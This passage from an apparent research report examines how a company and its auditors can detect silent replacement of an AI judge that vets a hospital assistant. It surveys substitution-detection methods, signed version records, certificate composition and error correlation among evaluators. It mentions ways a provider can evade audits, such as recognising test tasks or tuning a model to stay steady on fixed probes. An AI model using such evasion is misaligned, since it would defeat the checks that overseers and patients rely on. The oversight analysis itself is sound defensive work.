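If the genuine judge does sometimes give telltale answers, the company has to compare how often they occur instead of relying on a single one. The number of probes needed then rises much faster as the diverted share falls, roughly quadrupling each time the share halves.

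In either case, the reference answers have to come from the original judge, so it makes sense to collect them on the day of the audit. If the company starts collecting them after the provider has replaced the judge, it will record the substitute's answers as the standard.

### IRIS and its failures

The hard part is finding questions that different models answer differently. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers, coin flips or short random strings, because language models are poor at randomness and each deviates from it in its own way. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on answers from known models, then counts how many of the tested service's answers look unlike the claimed model's. It needs only the returned text, and it uses a small pilot to estimate how many queries an audit will take.

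The researchers tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many providers' models. For each of 272 pairs of a claimed model and a possible substitute, they mixed real answers from both models to imitate a provider that diverts some calls. In 218 of the pairs, the two models were different enough for the method to work. On those pairs, with 80 queries, IRIS detected the diversion 85% of the time when 30% of calls were diverted and 96% of the time when 50% were. It also estimated the share diverted, usually to within about four percentage points. When the substitute was a model it had never been trained on, it still detected the diversion 78% of the time when 30% of calls were diverted.

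At 10% diversion, 80 queries caught only 30% of cases, as expected. The models in the other 54 pairs were too alike to test. Many were close relatives, such as two Qwen models of different sizes. This is a problem because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money. Zhang and colleagues report an average false alarm rate of 1.7%, but the rate for one pair was 56%. A stricter statistical test lowered the highest rate to 39%, but it also reduced detection of the 30% diversions from 85% to 78%.

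Planning the number of queries in advance worked less well than the averages suggest. When the researchers ran the whole procedure with the goal of catching 30% diversions 90% of the time, it reached that target for only 18% of the pairs. They attributed this to the small reference sample, which had about 33 answers per pair for this step.

### Accusing an honest provider

A test can also be too sensitive. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model, IRIS found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which they attribute to real differences in precision and software. A company that moved its judge from one host to another would want to know about such a difference, but it would be wrong to accuse the new host of serving a different model.

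*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, whose providers may legitimately switch a model's reasoning mode on or off, add a system prompt or change the sampling settings. Earlier tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider that has changed a permitted setting can appear to be cheating. Six earlier methods each made this mistake in at least one case. IRIS, for instance, rejected in every audit an honest service that had switched reasoning off, and it kept false accusations near the intended 5% in only 7 of 18 test settings.

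More evidence makes this mistake more common. With the researchers' own measurements and a single reference configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. A larger sample only makes it more certain that the service differs from the reference, which was already true and doesn't show whether the model changed.

CertClaim starts from a list of every configuration that the provider may use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one, gives the service ordinary coding tasks and separate probes, and compares the results with each configuration. CertClaim rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration on the list is consistent with all the evidence. For one claimed model, Qwen3.5-27B, this cut false accusations from 69% to 1.4% on the same measurements.

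Lu and colleagues tested the method on eight claimed models, using 44 models in all. The rate of false accusations stayed acceptable in all 18 settings. On average, a substituted service looked more suspicious than an honest one 99.2% of the time.

It did worse with merged models, which blend the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. For these, the figure was 87.7%. Some merged models behaved more like the claimed model than the claimed model itself did under a different permitted setting. The method is also weaker if a provider can recognise the test and give it special treatment. Artificial test tasks were easy to recognise, but tasks drawn from the same projects as customers' ordinary requests were not. Auditors should therefore make their tests look like normal work, as Kalkar and colleagues recommended for testing human evaluators.

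CertClaim tests whether the service still runs the claimed model. A model judge with reasoning switched off is still the same model, but its verdicts may differ. The company should therefore list as permitted only configurations whose error rates it has measured. Otherwise, a judge could pass the identity test even though the flag limit is wrong for its configuration.

### Using saved verdicts as probes

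The company has an easier task than a customer who suspects a reseller, because it already has answers that the genuine judge marked. It can resubmit some of them and compare each new verdict with the original.

Judge A catches 90% of bad answers and judge B catches 70%, so they must disagree on at least 20% of bad answers. Suppose judge A gives a different verdict 2% of the time when it marks the same answer twice. The company could save 30 bad answers with judge A's verdicts, have the current judge mark them again each day, and raise an alarm whenever three or more verdicts change. If judge A were still in place, this check would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. If judge B had replaced it, the check would miss the change about 4% of the time. Thirty calls a day cost almost nothing, and the company could mix them in with the day's other answers.

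A new judge that is as good as judge A but has different blind spots would set off the same alarm. The alarm is reasonable, because the company can't know the new judge is as good until it has checked it against clinicians' labels. But because the saved answers don't change, they can't show how the judge handles newer ones.

### Disclosure duties

This testing would matter less if providers had to announce their changes. Facchini points out that their notice periods are currently only policies, which a provider can edit at any time. He suggests that legislators could require a new audit after a deprecation notice, and that contracts could include clauses on notice and stability. In his reading, the EU AI Act sets no notice period for changes to a model that someone else has built into a high-risk system.

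Abraham and Bucknall propose a more detailed duty with three triggers. A provider would repeat its safety evaluation if a change shifted the model's abilities or refusals beyond a threshold. It would update its documentation if the model's behaviour drifted on a large fixed set of prompts. It would also have a set time to log any change to a component such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the request-routing rules. The thresholds in their paper are only examples. They admit that a provider could tune its model to stay steady on the fixed prompts while it drifted elsewhere, and suggest changing the prompts regularly.

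The duty to log component changes looks the most useful for the hospital's chain, because it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing how large a change must be to count. It would cover a new safety filter, the kind of change Anthropic made to Fable 5 in July 2026, while a threshold on the model's abilities might not.

Customers may also need legal protection to check on providers. Six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they could cover it. Cohere, which came second of the nine on the overall scorecard, bans it outright. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers. A company that sends its own judge 30 old answers a day is unlikely to be sued, but an outside auditor comparing several providers' models has more reason to worry.

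### Signed version records

Facchini also proposes that every response include a record of the model the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the configuration. With this record, any customer whose software compared the two names would have detected Google's redirect from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. An auditor could also inspect the record a year later.

A model's name alone is not enough to show whether an evaluator has changed, though. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, but every response named the same model, so a customer who relied on the name would have had no reason to ask about a change. Facchini ran each repeat only once, so he can't say whether Anthropic had changed something or the model varies that much between runs.

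Su and colleagues tested a fuller record, with a digest for each of six components of a system, including the model, the instructions, the tools and the software that processes the output. Comparing the digests exposed every alteration in their main experiment and showed which component had changed, without using any test questions. But when they altered something outside those six components, every digest still matched, even though a third of the outputs changed in one case and more than three quarters in another. The comparison also flagged harmless changes, such as a reworded instruction that left every decision the same.

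The digests in that experiment were the simplest kind, which the operator declares for itself. A signature would also prove who issued the record and that nobody had edited it since, but a provider can still sign a false record. Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence, but it requires the provider's cooperation and suitable machines.

A signed record can reveal a change to a listed component before it affects any verdict. Saved verdicts can also reveal changes that nobody listed or admitted, but only if they affect how the judge marks the same answers. Either method would have been enough for judge B. The company could afford both, and the audit firm could require the results of both as a condition of the certificate.

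That condition would have to include telling the hospital. Providers notify their customers, and here the customer is the company, which could lose its certificate over the news. Unless the certificate requires the company to report a changed record or a failed check to the audit firm within a few days, and the audit firm to tell the hospital, the hospital could go on relying on judge A long after everyone else in the chain knew it was gone.

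## Whether separate certificates add up to an assurance of the whole

Even if the company reports every replacement and every new evaluator has a valid certificate, the hospital still has to work out what certificates for the parts imply for the whole chain. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Supply Chains* that AI components can rarely be combined without affecting one another. If an upstream update breaks a component, as could happen in Schnurr's hospital, the component's owner may be unable to reverse the effect. Some arithmetic gives a more exact answer, and at first it favours separate certificates.

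### Replacing three evaluators one at a time

Suppose the company splits its judge's work among three evaluators. A screener picks out the answers that need a closer look, a judge flags or passes each of those, and a reviewer confirms or overturns each flag. The company then replaces all three. Each replacement's certificate guarantees that, for every input, the chance of each verdict is within 2 percentage points of the old evaluator's.

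If we replace the screener first, the chance that the screener sends a given answer on changes by at most 2 percentage points. The judge and the reviewer still treat the same input the same way, so the chance that the chain counts the answer as bad also changes by at most 2 points.

Now replace the judge. The new screener may send it a different selection of answers, but this doesn't matter, because the judge's 2-point limit holds for every input. The outcome moves by at most another 2 points, and replacing the reviewer adds at most 2 more:

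change in the chance of any outcome ≤ 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points

Nobody had to test the three newcomers together, or even know which other evaluators they would work with. If every evaluator had such a certificate, the hospital could simply add up the numbers.

"Every possible input" is a very demanding condition. Most model judges give nearly the same verdict each time they read the same answer. If the old judge reliably passes an answer and the new one reliably flags it, the chance of a flag on that input has changed by almost 100 percentage points. A 2-point limit on every input therefore does not allow two such judges to disagree on any answer. The closest pair of evaluators in Sheppert's study disagreed on 10 of 100 answers, and the recommended replacement that Ku and Siddiqui examined reversed 38% of decisions.

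No test can cover every conversation a patient might have. But if a program only recounts flags or checks a signature, an engineer can prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. Separate certificates add up to an assurance of the whole for verifiers of this kind, and so far for hardly anything else in the hospital's chain.

### Why an average agreement rate is not enough

An average is much easier to measure, but it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the new judge disagrees with the old one on every long conversation and on nothing else, and long conversations make up 2% of what the screener sends it. Its certificate correctly reports 98% agreement. Then the company installs a new screener that flags long conversations more often, and they rise to 30% of the judge's work. The new judge now disagrees with the old one on 30% of cases, although it hasn't changed since the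 test. Its certificate was valid only for the chain in which the certifier tested it.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this kind of mistake reverses the ranking of two writing modules, each from a different AI system that produces literature reviews. Module A works with 20% of the papers it needs and scores 0.16, while module B works with 40% and scores 0.20. When both are given the same half of the papers, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.25. Testing both systems on more reviews would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

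Han, Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in seven published systems. Under a careful conventional analysis, 14 of the 21 possible pairings had a winner. Before looking at any scores, they rejected 11 of the 21 pairings because the two systems had received different evidence or ran on different models. Seven of the 14 winners were in the rejected pairings.

Average rates do add up in one situation. Suppose the company compares each newcomer with its predecessor on the cases that the old chain handled, and finds 2% disagreement each time. If it replaces the reviewer first, then the judge, then the screener, each newcomer receives its cases from evaluators that haven't been replaced yet. The 2% therefore still applies at every step, and the total is again at most 6%. A screener that sent on many more long conversations would do badly in this comparison, because they would count towards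 its disagreement rate.

This amounts to testing one particular chain, which requires access to all of it. A certifier who approves a judge for any customer to install can't do this. The usual certificates don't help either, because they list how often an evaluator is right but not how often it agrees with its predecessor.

The certificate would be easier to apply elsewhere if it listed agreement separately for each kind of case. Given 0% agreement for long conversations and 100% for the rest, the company could have calculated the drop to 70% itself. But the certifier has to know which kinds matter, and when Ameur and colleagues tried to certify a judge by kind of input, the average error was still 7.7 points.

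### Scores, and what later stages do to them

The sum above counts any change of verdict as a complete change. This is too strict for evaluators that pass on numbers, since a new judge that scored every answer 0.01 higher would count as different every time. Han, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how far scores move, and multiply each error by the sensitivity of the stages after it. If a stage has a sensitivity of 3, a difference of 0.01 in its input can change its output by up to 0.03.

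For three stages, with local errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ and sensitivities s₂ and s₃ for the later two:

total error ≤ e₃ + s₃e₂ + s₃s₂e₁

If each newcomer differs from its predecessor by 0.02 and every sensitivity is 1, the total error is 0.06, as before. If every sensitivity is 3, the error after the second stage is 0.02 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.08, and after the third it is 0.02 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.26. The three certificates are identical in both cases, so a hospital that read only the certificates could not tell which total applied, because sensitivity is a property of the stages that receive the error.

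Each local error must also hold for every input the stage could receive in the benchmark, so an average is not enough here either. Han, Zhang and colleagues could not test the formula on real systems, because the published ones accept a task only at the beginning and nobody can feed a chosen result into the middle. They instead built artificial four-stage chains from human-written reviews. The limit held for 95% of the chains after the first stage and for all of them after the later stages.

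By the last stage, the limit was no longer useful. The two versions of the formula gave limits of 1.465 and 3.378, both above the maximum possible distance of 1. The chains had moved by 0.685 on average.

They also tried to measure sensitivity in real systems by giving five published systems the same material to write up. None of the 100 runs amplified the difference in inputs when they cut the reports to a common length, but 62 did at full length.

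### The pass mark

The calculation fails if any stage uses a pass mark, because the formula needs a finite sensitivity for every stage and a pass mark doesn't have one. Under the company's 5% rule, a release with 4.99% of its answers flagged passes and one with 5.01% fails, so an arbitrarily small change in the flagged rate can reverse the decision.

The formula adds a fixed allowance for each stage where a sudden jump can occur, whether from a cut-off, a parsing failure or a shortened text. For a pass mark, the allowance must cover the chance that a release lands close enough to the limit for the accumulated error to push it across. If that error is half a point, and a tenth of the company's releases fall within that distance of the limit, the allowance is 10 points. That is more than the three newcomers could contribute together in the first example.

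The company can avoid this by leaving a margin. Suppose a new judge's flagged rate is never more than half a percentage point below the old judge's. If the company lowers the limit from 5% to 4.5%, any release that passes under the new judge would have had at most 5% flagged under the old one. The hospital keeps its protection, but the company holds back some releases that the old judge would have passed. A longer chain needs a wider margin. An accumulated error of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 would require a margin of about a quarter of the scale.

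### A replacement certificate for AI coding systems

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) turns the simple sum into a certificate that someone could check. It deals with an AI coding system that interprets a request, generates a program, tests it and decides whether to accept it. When somebody proposes a new prompt, model or tool, the certificate lists which differences count where one stage passes its output to the next, a limit on the change at each stage, the chance that the sampled figures are wrong, and the evidence behind the final check. If the limits hold, the chance of any final outcome that the certificate covers changes by at most the sum of the limits.

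Deciding which differences count makes the condition easier to meet. Two programs that both return a sorted copy of a list can count as the same even if their code differs. A program that also rearranges the original list counts as different only if the certificate covers what happens to the original. In the hospital's chain, a new judge that worded its reasons differently would count as unchanged if the reviewer saw only the flag, but not if the reviewer also read the reasons.

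The proof does not fully cover its intended use. Priami's limit for a stage applies to the difference between that stage's responses to two equivalent inputs, which covers a reworded prompt but not a new model. For a new model, the company would have to compare the new stage with the old one on equivalent inputs. The one-at-a-time argument would then give the same sum.

Priami tested the theory on six small sorting programs, running them on all 121 lists of up to four numbers and using invented probabilities for what each prompt would produce. A prompt with a 5% chance of leading to the wrong specification changed the final verdicts by half a point, well inside the limit. Another 20,000 trials with random numbers produced no violations. The tests used no language model, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that a real judge could qualify for such a certificate.

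The sampling formula suggests that this would be hard. To measure the difference between two judges to within 2 points on each of 1,000 answers, with at most a 5% chance that any measurement is off by more, the company would need about 60,000 verdicts from each judge on each answer, or 120 million in total. A less cautious formula would require fewer. But the limit also has to cover answers that nobody tested.

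Priami also proves the principle behind Ahn and Kim's fixed code. If the final check never accepts a bad program, no bad program gets through, whatever happens to the earlier stages. Model judges can't serve as such a check because they sometimes pass bad answers.

### A test that works for any upstream input

In *Trustworthiness as a Measurement Structure for Task Conformance in 6G Service Chains*, Han, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead ask which part of a chain is at fault when the end result is wrong. They study future mobile networks in which a customer's data passes through relays from several vendors, but the contract covers only what arrives. In their example, at least 94% of premium packets must arrive on time and at most 3% may go missing.

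Each relay's certificate gives the probability of every possible output for every possible input. The audit records each packet's state before and after a relay, and compares what the relay did with the certified probabilities for that input. Because the comparison uses the input the relay actually received, the differences average out to zero for any relay that follows its certificate, however much damage earlier relays have done. The chance of wrongly blaming a relay stays below a chosen level, even if an opponent picks the inputs during the audit.

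Han, Ling and colleagues simulated a chain of three relays in which the second treated 40% of premium packets as ordinary traffic, and the share arriving on time fell from 95.6% to 92.1%. They ran 300 audits of 100,000 packets each. Every audit flagged the second relay and none flagged the others, although the third was carrying the affected traffic. Measurements at the end of the chain could not have identified which relay was at fault, because a fault in the first could have had the same effect.

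The audit checks only what the contract mentions. When the second relay delayed 20% of ordinary packets instead of 10%, no audit detected the difference, because the contract covered only premium traffic.

For the hospital's chain, a similar certificate would list the judge's chance of flagging each kind of answer, and it would stay valid when a new screener changed the mix of answers. But a packet has only three possible states and two classes, and nobody has a comparable list for medical conversations. The method also assumes that the certified behaviour is exactly right, that the logs are authentic, and that a relay doesn't change its behaviour during the audit. The guarantee that holds for any upstream input covers only false alarms. Han, Ling and colleagues' guarantee that the audit will catch a faulty relay requires packets to behave independently of one another.

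They also prove that one trust score per stage can't predict the end result when the contract has two independent terms. For example, two streams of traffic can reach the last relay with the same share of packets on time and still finish with different losses. A judge's overall agreement rate can't predict the end result either, for the same reason.

### Flags are easier to trust than passes

Sometimes only grades are available, and these can't be added together. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) studies chains that translate a computer program, step by step, into a form that a solver can answer questions about. For each quality that matters, such as how well someone has checked the translation or which features of the program it preserves, the whole chain receives the lowest grade of any step. Kirsch checked the main rules in Lean, a proof-checking language.

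In Kirsch's system, if the solver reports that a program can fail, it supplies inputs that cause the failure. Anyone can run the original program on those inputs, so the failure can be confirmed even if every translator in between was faulty. If the solver reports that the program can never fail, there is no such input to run, and the user has to rely on every step being correct.

The hospital's chain has the same imbalance. When a judge flags an answer, a clinician can read it and see whether it is dangerous, whichever judge flagged it. The hospital has no such quick check when a judge passes 9,500 answers, so the certificates have to add up for the passes. Those are the verdicts that allow the assistant to be used with patients.

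Kirsch gives more weight to an answer when two independently built routes agree on it. Having a second evaluator check the first applies the same idea and depends on the two being independent.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict.

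For evaluators, the usual measure is error correlation. It is 0 if two evaluators make their mistakes independently and 1 if they always make them together. From the average correlation r in a panel of n judges, statisticians calculate how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Several studies in 2026 measured r. Yang and colleagues took repeated verdicts from the same judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) compared 21 configurations of judges that labelled products for online shops. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used judges from seven model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) mixed open-weight judges with frontier ones.

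| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five verdicts from one Qwen3 judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | About 1.0 |
| Five verdicts from one MiniMax judge | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 21 judge configurations labelling products | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
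| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labelled by 100 people. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average.

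Using judges from different model families helps, but less than one might hope. *SynthAVE* reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another (0.42 against 0.40). Frontier and open-weight judges shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Hard cases don't seem to explain the overlap, since adjusting for how difficult each case was for the open-weight judges barely changed the correlations on one data set and lowered them only slightly on the other.

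A more independent panel can give less accurate verdicts. On the RewardBench test, the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. Average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, average correlation can fall even as the majority's verdicts become less reliable.

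### Replacing one auditor with a relative of the other evaluator

Suppose the audit firm now uses its own model to reread every answer that judge A passes. Judge A misses 10% of bad answers, and so does the firm's model. In a release with 500 bad answers, the hospital might expect both to miss 1%, or five. The true number depends on the error correlation r:

bad answers that both miss = 500 × (0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5 + 45r

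If the firm's model comes from a different family, and the correlation is the 0.34 that *SynthAVE* measured, both miss about 20 of the same bad answers. The provider then retires the firm's model, and the firm replaces it with one from judge A's family. The new model also misses 10% of bad answers, so the firm can renew its certificate without changing any of its figures. But with a correlation of 0.53, both now miss about 29 of the same answers. If the firm had unknowingly installed judge A itself, and judge A repeated its own mistakes as often as Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 judges did, both readings would miss at least 47, and the second would catch almost none of the bad answers the first missed.

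These correlations come from other tasks, so the exact counts are only illustrative. Every certificate in the chain is still true. Judge A's error rates haven't changed, the firm's model is as good as its predecessor, and the firm is just as competent. But none of the certificates covers how much the two evaluators' errors overlap, and the hospital was relying on that overlap being small.

A certificate that matched the newcomer to its predecessor on every input would have prevented this, because the newcomer would miss the same answers and the overlap would not change. Error rates don't show which answers an evaluator misses. The firm could measure the overlap without new labels by running both models on the same labelled answers and counting the bad ones that both miss. Among 200 bad answers, the firm would expect independent models to both miss about 2 and related models about 12, a difference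 usually large enough to tell them apart. With a model from a different family, the count would be about 8, which is too close to 12 to distinguish reliably.

The firm might even do better with a weaker model. The open-weight judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right only 66% of the time. If such a model missed 34% of bad answers and its errors had a correlation of 0.07 with judge A's, the two together would miss about 22 of the 500 bad answers. A frontier model that missed only 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, would miss about 24 when paired with judge A. Yet anyone comparing only the two models' certificates would choose the frontier model.

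### Grading an auditor's independence

Rules on auditors mostly concern who controls and pays them. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose two more scales for grading independence, one for what the auditor shares with the system it checks and one for who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
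|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone signs them |
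| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | Nothing that anyone trained, or the auditor uses a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If nobody will disclose which model an auditor runs on, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1, so customers don't have to assume the best about a secretive provider.

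In the hospital's chain, the company pays the audit firm (2), the firm's original model came from a different family and vendor (2), and the firm relies on the company's own logs (1). The overall grade is 1. If the firm switches to the same model as judge A, with the same tools and hosting, the grade for sharing and the overall grade both fall to 0. The firm's accreditation would not reflect the change. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditor's impartiality but not shared models or altered evidence.

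They estimate how often an auditor catches a fault that the system it checks has missed, using assumed values for how often the two fail for the same reason. The estimates are 9.9% at grade 0 for sharing, 29.0% at grade 1, 50.9% at grade 2 and 85.9% at grade 3. They derived the assumed value for grade 2 from Kohli's panel and chose the others themselves.

The gap between related and unrelated auditors may be smaller than this. With the correlations from *SynthAVE* and a 10% miss rate for each evaluator, an auditor from the same family would catch 42% of the faults the system missed, and one from a different family would catch 59%. The unrelated auditor catches more in both sets of figures, but neither set comes from real audits.

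An overall grade can hide the kind of replacement that this scheme should expose. If the firm switches its second opinion to a different version of judge A's model, its grade for sharing falls from 2 to 1. The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three, was already 1 because of the logs, so it doesn't change. Yet by Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimate, the auditor now catches 29.0% of missed faults instead of 50.9%. They also calculated that among audits with an overall grade of 1, the chance of catching and reporting the hardest type of fault ranged from 0% to 51.6%. They therefore require the report to include all three grades. A hospital that received only the overall grade couldn't tell that its second opinion now came from a model closely related to the first.
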